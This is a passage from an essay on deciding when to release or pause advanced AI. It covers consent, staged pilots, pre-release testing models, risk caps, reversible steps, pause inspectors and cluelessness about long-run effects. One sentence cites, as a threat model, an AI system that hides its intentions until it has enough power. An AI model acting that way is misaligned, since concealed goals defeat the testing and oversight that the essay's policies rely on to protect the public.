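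Haggstrom also objects to how the decision is made. He thinks most people would refuse to accept any sizeable chance of an AI apocalypse in exchange for living to 1,000, and he wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom answers a similar complaint by saying that a patient can decide about surgery for herself and still want to know the odds. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it doesn't justify acting on the result without consent.

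### Waiting in order to learn

All of these models become less alarming if people can learn more before they commit themselves. Suppose a new system has a 90 percent chance of being safe. A year of full use is worth $10 billion if it is safe and causes $200 billion of harm if it is dangerous. Releasing it to everyone immediately loses $11 billion on average, which is worse than not releasing it. Now suppose the company first gives it to 1 percent of users for a month, and that this reveals whether it is safe. The pilot costs about $0.8 billion if the system is safe, because most users wait a month, and about $0.2 billion if it is dangerous. Running the pilot, then releasing the system only if it proves safe, is worth about $8.2 billion on average, so the company does better to run the pilot than to withhold the system.

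In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2025), the economist Joshua Gans argues that the case for delay depends on how regulators learn about harms. If they learn mainly by watching people use AI, delay postpones the learning too, so faster adoption can be better, especially if society can reverse it. If they learn mainly from laboratory work, they can learn while they wait. Both kinds of learning matter in practice. Laboratory tests would not have shown how Replika's users would grieve, but a company should find out whether a model helps terrorists before releasing it.

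Releasing an AI system is a poor way to learn about harms that nobody can undo. A pilot would be useless against a pathogen that spreads from its first victim, or a system that hides its intentions until it has enough power. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2023) finds that mandatory pre-release tests for harm to third parties don't by themselves produce the best outcome for society, because developers who don't pay for the harm still have a reason to release too much. If tests are cheap, combining them with developer liability comes close to the best outcome, even when developers can't afford to pay for all the harm. Liability can't do much about extinction, though, because nobody would be left to enforce it.

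Tests also change the choice of delay, because the best time to launch then depends on their results. Bostrom adds a model in which nobody knows the risk at the start, and each test fails with a probability equal to the current risk. These tests are weak, since a system with a 20 percent chance of killing everyone passes four times out of five. In one scenario, testing lengthened the average wait from 1.3 to 3.2 years and lowered the average risk at launch from 20.2 to 17.3 percent. In another, it shortened the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raised the risk from 15.4 to 16.9 percent. Both were improvements by the model's own measure. A plan that responds to the results does better than any date fixed in advance, provided the people in charge are willing to stop when a test fails.

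Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, considers a regulator who makes two promises before she knows how much protection safety research provides. She caps the monthly risk of catastrophe, and she limits how many months late each advance in AI may arrive, so that a foreign rival doesn't take the lead. The numbers again come from the AI Futures Project's scenario, which takes 18 months at full speed and carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe.

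In this scenario, the final model without any protection would be about 57 times as dangerous as the cap allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if the company devotes all its chips to safety research, or about 17 months in total. The regulator has 30 months, the original 18 plus 12 of permitted delay. If safety research is less than 57 percent as productive as the scenario assumes, no rule can meet both the cap on danger and the limit on delay.

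One policy does nearly as well as this limit allows. The company spends the first 12 months only on safety research, then follows its original schedule a year late. Its stock of chips quadruples during that year, so it can follow the schedule with an eighth of its chips instead of half and put the rest into safety. This policy keeps both promises if safety research is at least 69 percent as productive as assumed. At 69 percent, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value of five years of AI services. If the regulator knew that research was as productive as the scenario assumes, she could shorten the first phase to 7.5 months, and customers would lose 4.1 percent. Better evidence about how productive safety research is would therefore be valuable even before anyone used the research to make a model safer.

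The model assumes that the company obeys and that the rival's progress doesn't depend on what the regulator does. Either assumption could be wrong, and a rival that keeps going during the 12 months might be less careful than the company that stopped.

### Deciding without defensible probabilities

If nobody can defend a probability of catastrophe, a regulator can set a limit on risk without calculating the exact balance of costs and benefits. The AI Futures Project suggests a limit of 1 percent existential risk per company per month, as judged by outside assessors. If three companies each used their full allowance for 18 months, the total risk would be about 42 percent. Britain's safety regulator suggests that an industrial site should impose at most a 1 in 10,000 risk of death per year on a member of the public. Over a year, the proposed AI limit would allow each company more than 1,000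 times that risk.

To apply a limit on risk, assessors also have to estimate the missing probability of catastrophe. Companies avoid some of this difficulty by setting limits on abilities that testers can check, such as whether a model gives novices meaningful help with biological weapons. But choosing which abilities trigger which safeguards still requires a judgment about the risk, and a fixed limit treats a model just below it as harmless. A fixed limit also ignores benefits, so the same rule applies to a trivial product and a cure for cancer.

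Another approach is to prefer reversible steps, such as keeping a model on the company's own servers instead of publishing its weights. Anthropic took a reversible step when it launched Fable 5 with nearly all biology questions blocked, and it loosened the filter about two months later. But reversibility doesn't always favour caution, because deaths during a delay are permanent and a temporary ban can create agencies and companies with an interest in keeping it.

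Some cheap measures would make it easier to pause AI later if that became necessary, without slowing it much now. A government could require companies to report very large training runs, or train inspectors who can confirm that a data centre is idle. Suppose the inspectors cost $20 million a year for ten years. Using the value of American lives given earlier, they would be worth the money if they lowered the chance of extinction by only 6 in 100 million.

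That figure should make an evaluator more suspicious of the method, because almost any proposal passes such a test. Someone who dislikes the inspectors could say there is a 1 in 10 million chance that they provoke a war that ends humanity, and by the same test the inspectors would be a bad idea. When both guesses are invented, a calculation based on them is not evidence either way. The better argument for the inspectors is that there is a clear account of how they would help, and they would do little damage if that account is wrong.

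### When long-run effects are unknown

A more general objection is that this problem affects every decision. A filter that turns away a nursing student might cause her to visit the library, meet her future husband and have a child who starts a war or cures a disease. Effects like these continue for centuries and may be far larger than anything in the evaluator's table. If the evaluator has no idea what they are, how can she say that the total effect is positive? Philosophers call this problem *cluelessness*. James Lenman used it in 2000 to argue against the view that the rightness of an act depends on its consequences.

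The usual reply is that when an evaluator has no more reason to expect an unknown effect to be good than bad, the possible benefits and harms cancel out in her estimate. For example, the student's child is as likely to exist because the filter allowed her question as because it blocked it. The evaluator can't know the actual total, but she can still base her best estimate on the effects she has evidence about.

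Hilary Greaves argued in 2016 that we can assume unknown long-run effects cancel out only in some cases. Often there are specific reasons to expect a large long-run benefit and specific reasons to expect a large long-run harm, and with no principled way to compare them, assuming they cancel would be a guess. A pause on AI could give safety researchers the time they need, or it could hand the lead to a less careful country. Early work on RLHF is hard to assess for the same reason, since it may have made later models safer and also brought dangerous ones closer.

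Not knowing the long-run effects of acting is no reason to prefer waiting, because waiting has unknown long-run effects too. Some long-run effects are also easier to judge than others. Extinction is permanent, so an evaluator who thinks the future is likely to be good has a reason to avoid it without tracing the consequences for centuries. And for many safety measures, the specific arguments about long-run effects are weak. Nobody has a good reason to think that a filter against fraudulent bank letters will change the course of history, so counting letters and complaints remains a sensible way to judge it.

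There are strong specific arguments for and against a long pause, and an evaluator may have to report that she can't tell whether its total effect is positive. She can still compare versions of the pause. A pause that ends on a fixed date unless legislators renew it, and that pays for research into the disputed risks while it lasts, gives people more chances to correct a mistake than one without an end date.
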